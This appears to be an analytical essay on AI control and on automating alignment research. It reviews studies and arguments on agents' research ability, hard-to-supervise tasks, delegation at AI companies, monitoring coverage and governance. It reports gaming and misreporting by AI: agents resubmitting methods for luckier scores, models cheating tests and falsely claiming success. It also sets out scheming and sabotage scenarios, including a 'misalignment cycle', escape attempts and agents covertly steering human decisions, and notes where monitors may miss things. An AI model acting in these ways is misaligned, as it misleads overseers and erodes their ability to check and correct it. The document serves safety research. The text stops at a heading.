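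A model can learn to pass particular tests without behaving better in general, so the researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method improved scores on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations simulated with an auditing tool called Petri, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. But when agents had only one benchmark to work on, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so the quality of the result depended on someone having already built several good tests.

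### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had all published on at least one of the ten and had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

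Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how well it worked, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each attempt. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high. And researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

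They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. People's ideas didn't help the search much, as agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

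Another experiment is closer to what a company would need if each AI is to help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training of the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The researchers also used Petri to guide and measure the improvements, so the model may have improved more on Petri than elsewhere.

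A monitor that read the agents' records after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheating affected a method that the study reports. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

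### Open-ended questions

Much research has no benchmark score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They asked an agent to answer the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

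They did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

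The agents also got good advice but didn't use it properly. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI tools, and across dozens of rounds none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats and carried on.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor, and nearly all the same problems appeared when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

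Kirgis and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the model's general ability doesn't explain why it succeeded in one study and failed in the other. The difference probably comes from the kind of task. In Anthropic's study, people had already decided what to measure, and a program scored each attempt within the hour. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to judge which evidence would settle the question and when its approach had failed. These results date from the middle of 2026, and companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

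OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research, is consistent with both studies. The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August, its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. However, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. These figures cover research at OpenAI in general, and the company used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how well agents do alignment research.

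### Empirical and conceptual research

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith explains why some of it is much easier to check than the rest. Tasks with a number to improve, like those in Anthropic's study, are the easiest. What he calls empirical alignment research is the next easiest, and it resembles ordinary science. Researchers run an experiment, argue about what it means and test their interpretations with further experiments. This work may not have a single score, but people have a good record of judging similar work in physics and biology, and he thinks they can judge much of alignment research the same way.

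People can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, without this help from experiments. Such research includes working out how a future AI might go wrong, defining what alignment should mean, and deciding whether the combined evidence justifies using a new system. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and political debate, where intelligent people have disagreed for centuries, and thinks humans have a pretty weak record of judging such work.

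As AI improves, researchers can test more of the questions they once could only speculate about. For example, they can now use real models to test parts of the question of whether an AI would deceive the people training it. But they have to answer some questions before they can test the answer, such as whether the next system is safe enough to build.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work slightly differently. He separates experiments from the direct work of making a particular AI more aligned, and groups benchmark design with conceptual research, although experimenters usually design benchmarks too. By his division, the agents in Anthropic's study did direct and empirical work after people had done the conceptual part. Anthropic (2026) draws a similar line in its announcement of the study, calling it "enormously challenging" to measure the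 success of alignment research even though benchmarks can measure common failures.

Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He aims first for an AI that can do all of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously hopeful that building such an AI will mostly take experiments like those researchers already run, and won't need a major conceptual advance that nobody could test. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly hopes for a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well.

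People would still have to decide whether to trust alignment research done by AI. When a colleague presents a surprising result, other researchers judge the work itself, but they also rely on knowing that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that it is harder to get evidence that an AI was trying to get it right. Reviewers therefore have to find more of the mistakes by reading the research, which is hardest in conceptual work.

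### How an AI that isn't scheming can mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI make the most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research. They argue that even AIs that aren't secretly working against anyone could persuade people that a dangerous successor is safe.

Their argument starts from the purpose of the research, which is to inform the overall safety assessment a company needs before it uses a new AI. This assessment estimates how likely the AI is to be scheming. Making that estimate involves fuzzy tasks, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even though they can't write down exact rules for doing so. Others are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is wrong in systematic ways.

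One such task is deciding what a test result implies. A company can't safely give an AI the power to do serious harm just to see how it behaves. It has to test something else, such as honesty in a laboratory exercise, and judge how well the result predicts what the AI would do with that power. Another such task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. If people judge work on either task badly, an AI that learns from their judgements will repeat their mistakes, and reviewers with the same blind spots will approve them.

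Scientists have made systematic mistakes before. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Later work usually corrects such mistakes. Alignment researchers might not get the chance to correct theirs, because a company that relies on an overconfident assessment could release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

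Human researchers also make mistakes that their reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find.

Their main reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors reviewers notice. So when reviewers find no errors in such an AI's paper, that is weaker evidence that the paper is right. AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no person would make them. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the AI being tested.

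Research done by AIs is also likely to share more hidden weaknesses than research done by people, because copies of one model all have the same training, while human researchers went to different schools and read different books. The volume of AI research makes these shared weaknesses harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Finally, aligning a superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow, in which case they couldn't find the errors however long they looked.

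Current models give some support to these worries. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach from the literature, which is evidence of shared habits. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The argument that people won't be able to catch later ones is a prediction that nobody has yet tested on AIs that can do top-level alignment research.

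### Ten papers that share an assumption

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AIs behave, their combined evidence is much weaker than it looks.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 40% chance that a new AI is a schemer. Each paper reports a favourable result, which an honest AI would produce 80% of the time. A schemer would produce it 40% of the time if the theory behind the paper is true and 80% of the time if it is false. There is a 20% chance that the theory is false.

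For a single paper, the chance that a schemer produces a favourable result is:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%

An honest AI is therefore 80/48, or 1.67, times as likely as a scheming one to produce it. If ten papers relied on ten separate theories, these ratios would multiply, and an honest AI would be 1.67¹⁰, or about 165, times as likely to produce the results. The chance that the AI is scheming would fall from 40% to 0.4%.

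If all ten papers rely on one theory, there is still a 20% chance that the theory is false, in which case none of the ten results helps distinguish an honest AI from a schemer. An honest AI is therefore only about 5 times as likely as a schemer to produce all ten results, and the chance that the AI is scheming is still 12%.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if each paper has its own theory | Chance of scheming if all share one theory |
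|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 30 | about 0.00001% | 12% |

A company that treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 30. More papers of the same kind wouldn't help, because the risk can't fall below about 12% while the doubt about the theory remains. An eleventh paper based on a separate theory would bring the risk down to 7%.

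Real papers share some assumptions and not others, so the error would usually be smaller than this but harder to see. Some shared assumptions may be ones that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that dependencies can exist within a group of papers even when no two of them seem related. Dependencies can also appear suddenly, if a more capable AI learns to do something that all the papers assumed it couldn't.

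### Convincing research that is wrong

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth raises a similar worry for different reasons. In the failure he considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks an AI that can speed up research for a way to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The team can't test the solution without building a superintelligence, and its experience is with much weaker systems. The company believes the problem is solved and goes ahead.

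He thinks the obvious precautions could fail too. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but an argument that sounds good to a few particular researchers is easier to find than a real solution. The AI might flatter the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. Even if somebody examined the AI and correctly concluded that it isn't scheming, its research could still be wrong.

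This directly affects how much the time gained through control is worth. Control doesn't guard against honest mistakes. A company could keep its AI under perfect control for eight months and still end up with a persuasive but false solution to alignment. If that solution led the company to build something it would otherwise have held back, it would be worse off than a company that knew it had no solution. Shlegeris is keen on research into getting useful work from AIs that aren't scheming, but he considers it a separate problem from control that needs somewhat different techniques.

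The shadow evaluations both support Wentworth and count against him. As he would expect, the agents produced poor research and presented it as better than it was. But his story requires bad research that convinces people, and this research didn't fool anybody, including the AI reviewers. However, the human reviewers were unusually well prepared, because they had already answered the question themselves. Reviewers of research on aligning superintelligence won't have that advantage, because nobody has solved that problem.

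Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If experts disagree this much about papers written by humans in an established field, a few favourable reviews are little reason to trust an AI's solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

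### Tests that nobody can safely run

Charlie Griffin, who works with AISI's alignment team, explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) why research that makes AI more capable suffers less from this problem. Griffin points out that trying an idea for real is usually the most informative test, but also the most dangerous. A drug developer learns most from treating patients, but the patients may die if the drug fails. Experiments in a dish are safe but may not predict what happens in a person.

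Developers can test many commercial skills in increasingly realistic steps. A developer could train an AI to make money in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally by running a company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, but a failure would only lose money and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. A company can also get feedback safely on an idea for making AI more capable by checking whether benchmark scores go up, even though the resulting AI might be dangerous.

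The final test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence that may be misaligned, and nobody could learn from a failure. Safer tests on weaker AIs are useful only if their results hold for much stronger ones. Griffin thinks this depends partly on whether AI changes gradually from one model to the next, and one reader of his note thought progress had so far been continuous enough to be reassuring. If the difference in feedback persists, AI could speed up its own development much more than it speeds up alignment. OpenAI concedes that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

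Control can make more of these tests safe. A company can see how an AI below the catastrophe threshold behaves and survive being wrong about it. When better defences raise the threshold, the company can safely study more capable AIs, and the final leap to AIs it can't control becomes smaller. Control has this benefit even if AIs do none of the research.

A schemer might behave well in these tests too, so the company would learn much more from bad behaviour than from good.

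### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main ways to get AIs to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. One is generalisation: training an AI on tasks that people can check and hoping it does equally well on tasks they can't. For example, an AI trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. It would be hard to know whether this had worked, because people would have to judge the new tests.

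The evidence for generalisation is mixed. AIs do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to direct training, since people can judge writing quite reliably. The methods in Anthropic's study worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, which is encouraging because it shows that a repair can carry over to a similar test. But it doesn't show that an AI with good judgement about benchmarks can also judge well what they mean.

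The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AIs to help people check work that they couldn't check alone. People might break a large question into smaller ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides while a person judges a single crucial point. AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many of the real flaws, which is modest evidence that such help can work. But an AI reviewer with the same training as the AI researcher may have the same blind spots. Carlsmith notes that a large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, however finely someone divided the work.

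Even after breaking up a question, people also have to judge how much evidence one experiment provides about a different AI, and combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods can't do this properly. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how one uncertain claim affects the probability of another. These would correct the error in the example of the ten papers if somebody knew about the shared theory and included it.

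Another proposal is to reduce the amount of evidence people have to combine. An AI would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers would score the AI on whether a separate AI could predict the findings of the full body of research from the new studies. People could then examine those studies carefully. So far this is only an idea. It would make the research easier to read, but it would preserve any mistake that runs through all of it.

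Researchers could also test the methods used to check AI's work. One team could have an AI hide errors in a set of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. Or non-experts could use AI to judge questions in a field where experts know the answers. Shadow evaluations are similar in that the reviewers already know a good answer. Tests like these are useful for showing that a method fails, but a method that passes might still fail on questions that no expert can answer.

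Carlsmith hopes that AIs can do much of this work. People can test a method of checking by experiment, so AIs that are good at empirical research could try out thousands of variations. They could also speed up interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might show whether an AI is trying to get the right answer. People would then use the improved methods to judge the conceptual research they can't test directly. The plan makes sense because it starts with work AIs have begun to do well, but how far it will get is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues report that considerable effort has so far produced minimal progress on training AIs to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably.

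### What extra time would advance now

Extra months would help least with repairing failures that already have good benchmarks, because calendar time doesn't limit that work. Anthropic's agents needed at most two days per failure, so an eight-month delay would allow about 120 searches for a repair, one after another.

Harder failures take more time to study. Five agents trying 150 methods between them need 30 rounds of experiments, which take 15 hours if each round involves half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after an AI had been working for a week, 30 rounds would take seven months, nearly all of an eight-month delay. More agents could try more methods at once, but they would have fewer earlier results to learn from. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents that couldn't read one another's results closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% for agents that could. Chen and colleagues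 expect alignment to improve more slowly as failures take longer to observe, so extra months would directly help research that depends on slow experiments.

Extra time would also let people build tests for failures that have none, either because the failures are new or because they were too rare in weaker models for anyone to bother. Without a test, agents have no score to improve. Agents can write the code and run the trials, but in 2026 people still had to decide what was worth measuring. In open-ended experiments, agents save researchers a great deal of engineering but still need them to notice when an approach has failed.

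Conceptual research would gain the least from AI help, so eight more months would bring little more than eight months of human thought. Conceptual research may still be the best use of the time, because the value of much other work depends on it. In the example of the ten papers, a company could use the extra months to have agents produce twenty more of the same kind, and the real chance of scheming would stay at 12%. If its researchers instead tested the theory behind the papers, and became confident enough to lower their estimate of the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 3%.

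## Will the time gained go to alignment or to faster AI development?

Extra months help alignment only if people and their AI systems spend them on alignment. An AI that can run alignment experiments can also run most other AI experiments, and its owner usually has a stronger commercial reason to run those. Control could therefore help developers build more capable AI sooner, which would use up some of the time control was meant to provide.

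### The objection that control speeds up development

In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, a critic argued to Buck Shlegeris that if alignment research is on course to finish too late, finding a way to get useful research out of AIs that may be scheming would not change that. The critic expected the people who make AI more capable to adopt the method at least as eagerly as alignment researchers, so both kinds of research would speed up.

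The critic also thought control could strengthen the incentive to build smarter AI. If scheming AIs did obviously poor research, companies would have less reason to pay for more powerful ones. Control would remove this deterrent if it made those AIs useful anyway.

Shlegeris answered that this is a general argument against anything that gives developers more options early in the period of explosive AI progress, but that this doesn't make it wrong. The same argument would count against an easy way to make AIs honest, because companies would trust honest AIs with more of every kind of work. He still thought developing methods that improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness was a good bet, and expected it to help in all the scenarios he had considered. The critic agreed that the argument was general, and said it applied to most alignment plans that don't include a pause.

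A better trade-off lets a company do the same work with less risk or more work with the same risk. Shlegeris's bet succeeds if companies use a reasonable part of the improvement to reduce risk, or if they use the additional work for alignment. A company that fears its competitors might do neither.

### A race between alignment and development

AI helps alignment get done in time only if it speeds up alignment research more than AI development. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that alignment needs eight more years of work at today's speed and the catastrophe threshold is four years of development away. Without more help from AI, alignment is half finished when developers reach the threshold. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, alignment takes two years, but developers reach the threshold in one, when alignment is again half finished.

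Researchers have just as much alignment work left when the danger arrives, even though they now finish it one year late instead of four. Everyone has also lost three years for work that AI doesn't speed up much, such as passing laws.

If both speeds stay constant:

alignment work done by the threshold = distance to the threshold × (alignment speed-up / development speed-up)

Suppose the threshold is four years of development away at today's speed, and alignment needs eight years of work. To finish alignment in time, AI has to speed it up more than twice as much as development. If control raises the threshold by one year of development, the required ratio falls to 8/5, or 1.6.

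| Distance to the threshold | Development speed-up | Alignment speed-up | AI reaches the threshold after | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | none | none | 4 years | 4 of 8 years |
| 4 years | 4 times | 4 times | 1 year | 4 of 8 years |
| 4 years | 4 times | 8 times | 1 year | 8 of 8 years |
| 5 years | 4 times | 4 times | 15 months | 5 of 8 years |
| 5 years | 4 times | 6.4 times | 15 months | 8 of 8 years |

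So far the example assumes that control doesn't change either speed, which the critic doubts. Suppose instead that companies without good control distrust their AIs and use them sparingly, so both kinds of research go only twice as fast. AI then reaches the threshold in two years, after four years' worth of alignment work. Good control raises the threshold by a year's worth of development, but it also makes companies comfortable using AI freely. Both kinds of research then go four times as fast, and AI reaches the higher threshold in 15 months.

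Control has brought the dangerous date forward by nine months, as the critic feared, but alignment researchers are still better off because they have done five years of work instead of four. If alignment work sped up only threefold, which is plausible because people find it harder to check, they would have done only 3.75 years of work, and control would have made things worse. Control breaks even when alignment work speeds up by a factor of 3.2.

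The critic conceded that using AI did have one benefit, which is that it keeps alignment researchers from falling further behind, even if it isn't enough for them to catch up. If AI makes development ten times as fast and alignment researchers don't use it, developers reach the threshold after only about five months of alignment work. If alignment researchers also work ten times as fast, they get through four years of work in that time.

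Judging control in this race also requires knowing where the AI labour goes. Raising the threshold by a year helps alignment as much as speeding up alignment work by another 25%. A company can cancel this benefit if it adopts better control and then shifts its AIs towards AI development.

The objection that control speeds up AI development applies to some kinds of control more than others. A more secure server raises the capability threshold for catastrophe without making the AI inside it better at research. Monitoring that lets AIs work without a person watching also raises the threshold, but it removes a constraint that had been slowing development.

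Control that stops AIs from sabotaging safety research might speed up alignment more than it speeds up AI development. A scheming AI has a reason to do safety research badly, since good alignment research could expose it, but it may have no such reason to sabotage work on making AI more capable.

### How much AI research companies have already delegated

The objection is also weaker if companies would hand their research to AI whether or not they could control the AI. They have already delegated a great deal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed.

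| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that AI wrote | over 90% (November 2026) | reported by Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research in which AI does at least large parts of the work | over 90% | reported by Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research that AI "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | reported by Anthropic |
| Agent workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research | 5.7 (November 2026) | reported by OpenAI |
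| Agent activity that people review at Anthropic | about 0.0001% or less | inferred from Anthropic's figures |
| Agents' coding sessions that OpenAI escalates for review | 0.001% to 0.01% | inferred from OpenAI's figures |

The companies reported the first four figures about themselves, and Pistillo and colleagues calculated the last two from the companies' numbers. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a reason to make its AI look productive.

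Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is weaker than the word suggests. Anthropic also said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

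METR's investigation gives some outside support. thezvi quotes its finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to METR, noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

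Companies are delegating research to their AI agents without waiting for proof that they can control them. At present, better control probably does more to make this delegation safer than to increase it.

### How much of the agents' work people check

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues infer that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

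Such a small share may be enough if the monitors pick out the right cases and people recognise what they are looking at. Banks don't have people inspect every card payment either. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. They found no published test of how well the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss, and they propose that companies plant flaws and report how many go unnoticed.

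People can also be slow to act on a warning. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the agent's run for another two and a half hours. An agent working 50 times as fast as a person, the speed in Greenblatt's estimate of AI labour, could do about three weeks of human work in that time.

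Careful checking takes time that competitors may not want to spend. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company says sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Eliminating this wait would let a single session do up to five times as much, although total output would rise by less if the company ran short of computing power.

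As AI takes over more of the work, the remaining human steps delay a larger share of it, so removing each one becomes more tempting. The critic's objection is strongest here, because a company that trusts its automated monitors may stop using people to check the work, and much of the resulting speedup would go to AI development.

### Which decisions people still make

In Redwood Research's plan, people choose to make the handoff once they have good evidence that an AI is trustworthy. Pistillo and colleagues describe companies drifting into a handoff because those that keep people involved lose out to competitors. Agents take over the work, then the checking of that work, and finally the decisions.

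So far, decisions have shifted from people to AI less than other work has. People still set the main research directions, and senior staff and safety committees still make decisions such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions too, but their evidence doesn't show this. The 26% figure they rely on covers tasks in which people still supervise and approve the results.

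In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Anthropic is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

A person's approval may also give them little control over a decision if an AI has framed the choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant had an AI agent with secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They might have chosen some of those options anyway, so the agents probably changed fewer than 86% of the choices. The result is still a reason to doubt that a chief executive's signature keeps a decision under human control.

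Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, citing OpenAI's account of its research and a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's stated target is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. This is narrower than a complete handoff, because OpenAI could build such a system and still keep people in charge of it. Anthropic writes that AI able to build its own successor is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

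### How computing power is divided between safety and other research

Outsiders would learn more about the race from how companies divide their AI labour than from how much they have. Anthropic has published partial data on this division. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking how companies allocate computing power, and *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, gives the results for 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for research and development led by AI.

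The second figure somewhat weakens the critic's argument, because safety made up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-led work than of its research as a whole. But about 88% of the computing power for that AI-led work still went to other purposes.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a company would have to shift its resources to win the race in the example. Suppose that with 6% of computing power going to safety, AI speeds up alignment and development equally. Suppose also that the speed of progress in each field rises with the square root of its computing power, so that quadrupling it only doubles the speed.

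| Threshold | Ratio of speed-ups needed | Share of computing power that alignment needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years of development away | 2 | about 20% |
| 5 years of development away | 1.6 | about 14% |

Under these assumptions, a company with today's threshold would have to more than triple safety's share, while one that had raised the threshold by a year would have to slightly more than double it. Control and reallocation therefore work well together. If progress rose in direct proportion to computing power, the required shares would be only about 11% and 9%.

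The real relationship could be quite different. Safety includes more than alignment, so alignment may get less than 6%. But some alignment research needs little computing power, such as the half-hour, single-chip training runs in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. More chips wouldn't help much where progress depends on human judgement.

Anthropic's figures are weak evidence because they cover one company for a single week and Anthropic measured them itself. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's investigation was going to verify how much computing power Anthropic allocated to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through. The OpenAI figures they cite count agents' workdays without separating safety from other research. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow development, so the July split doesn't show what companies would do with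 time gained that way.

### How misalignment could pass to later generations

Putting more AI labour into alignment helps only if the AIs are trying to succeed. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI helps to build its successor and passes on its misalignment.

The cycle begins when a company gives a misaligned AI a role in its research without knowing it is misaligned. This could easily happen, because standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The AI could influence the data or feedback that shapes the next model, hold back research that would have made that model safer, or sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company would see good results and give the new model the same role. That model would be more capable and might have more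 authority, so it could do the same to its successor more easily.

A misaligned AI may fail to pass its aims on to a successor, because it would face its own alignment problem and might be no better at solving it than people are. It might even prefer not to be replaced. But sabotaging people's attempt to align a model is much easier than aligning that model with something else, and a failed attempt is enough to endanger people.

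Some invented probabilities show how the risk could build up. Suppose the first generation has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Each later generation also has a 10% chance if its predecessor was aligned, but a 90% chance if it was misaligned. The probability of misalignment rises to 18% in the second generation and 34% in the fifth.

| What people manage to do | Chance that the fifth generation is misaligned |
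|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Make certain that the first generation is aligned | 30% |
| Cut the chance of passing misalignment on from 90% to 50%, in every generation | 16% |

Ensuring that the first generation of AIs is aligned helps little here, because misalignment can still arise in any later generation. This conclusion assumes that aligned AIs are no better than people at aligning their successors. If Greenblatt is right that they would get better at it with each generation, aligning the first generation would matter much more.

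Independent checks on every new generation help more in this example, and control is one way to provide them. Control can limit what an AI can do to its successor's training and tests, but only while people, or AIs they have good reason to trust, still oversee that work. Once AI systems choose the research, run the tests and approve the results, a misaligned one could do damage through decisions that look reasonable. For example, it could approve safety experiments that waste resources, and people who no longer knew why the company was running them would be unlikely to notice.

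## Does control help or hinder governance?

Competition may keep companies from spending extra time on alignment, but governments could make all of them slow down. Control could give governments more time to pass laws and negotiate agreements. But governments often act only after something has gone wrong, so control could also delay action by preventing the incidents that would prompt it.

### The lost-warnings objection

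Kulveit (2025) argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control might make a catastrophe more likely by preventing smaller accidents. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment research is going reasonably well. If it is failing, control may prevent the moderately large accidents that would have alarmed people, leaving only warnings too small to have any effect before a full takeover. He describes this as mostly a guess about how events will unfold.

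His main reason is that the world already resists takeover by any single agent. An AI that got past its developer would still have to overcome governments, and China's, for example, would be hard to overthrow. So when control stops a misaligned AI, the rest of society would usually have stopped it anyway and learned from the experience. With control, the first failure everyone sees comes from an AI strong enough to defeat the control measures, and society may not be able to stop it.

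Some invented numbers show when the lost warning would matter. Suppose a misaligned AI tries to escape. Without control, it gets out and has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe before anyone can stop it. If people stop it, the incident has a 50% chance of leading governments to act. The later risk from more capable AI is 10% if they act and 40% if they don't.

risk without control = 5% + 95% × (50% × 10% + 50% × 40%) ≈ 29%

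With control, the company catches the AI and there is no early catastrophe. Let q be the chance that governments act on the news of a caught attempt:

risk with control = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 40%

Control reduces the risk if q is above about 38%. If the company keeps the attempt secret and q is only 10%, the risk with control is 37%, which is higher than the risk without it.

| Chance that an escaped AI causes a catastrophe | Risk without control | Lowest q at which control is no worse |
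|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 48% |
| 5% | 29% | 38% |
| 10% | 33% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% |

The objection is therefore strongest for weak AIs, which would probably do limited harm if they escaped. If an escaped AI would have a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe, preventing the escape is worthwhile even if nobody learns from the attempt.

### Whether catching an AI counts as a warning

Redwood Research argues that catching an AI misbehaving can provide the warning without the disaster. One defender of control thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it, let AIs succeed at escape or sabotage, and hope that the resulting alarm outweighed the added danger.

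A critic replied that it matters who gets the evidence, because humanity isn't a single team and a company that catches its AI misbehaving might tell nobody. The critic's example was Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose strange conversations frightened some people outside the AI companies in early 2023. The critic guessed that with proper control measures, the public would never have seen it. Another sceptic accepted that control can catch an AI misbehaving, but worried that the company might keep using it.

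Whether control helps governance depends largely on which measures a company uses. A well-secured server may block an escape attempt without anyone noticing, whereas a monitor leaves a record that the company can publish. Airlines learn a lot from near misses because pilots report them, and AI companies could do the same.

The public now learns mostly what the companies choose to disclose. Pistillo and colleagues found that disclosure of how much research companies delegate to AI is voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. A legal duty to report failed escape attempts would answer much of Kulveit's objection, although a report of a near miss will probably never alarm people as much as an accident.

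### The incidents of 2026

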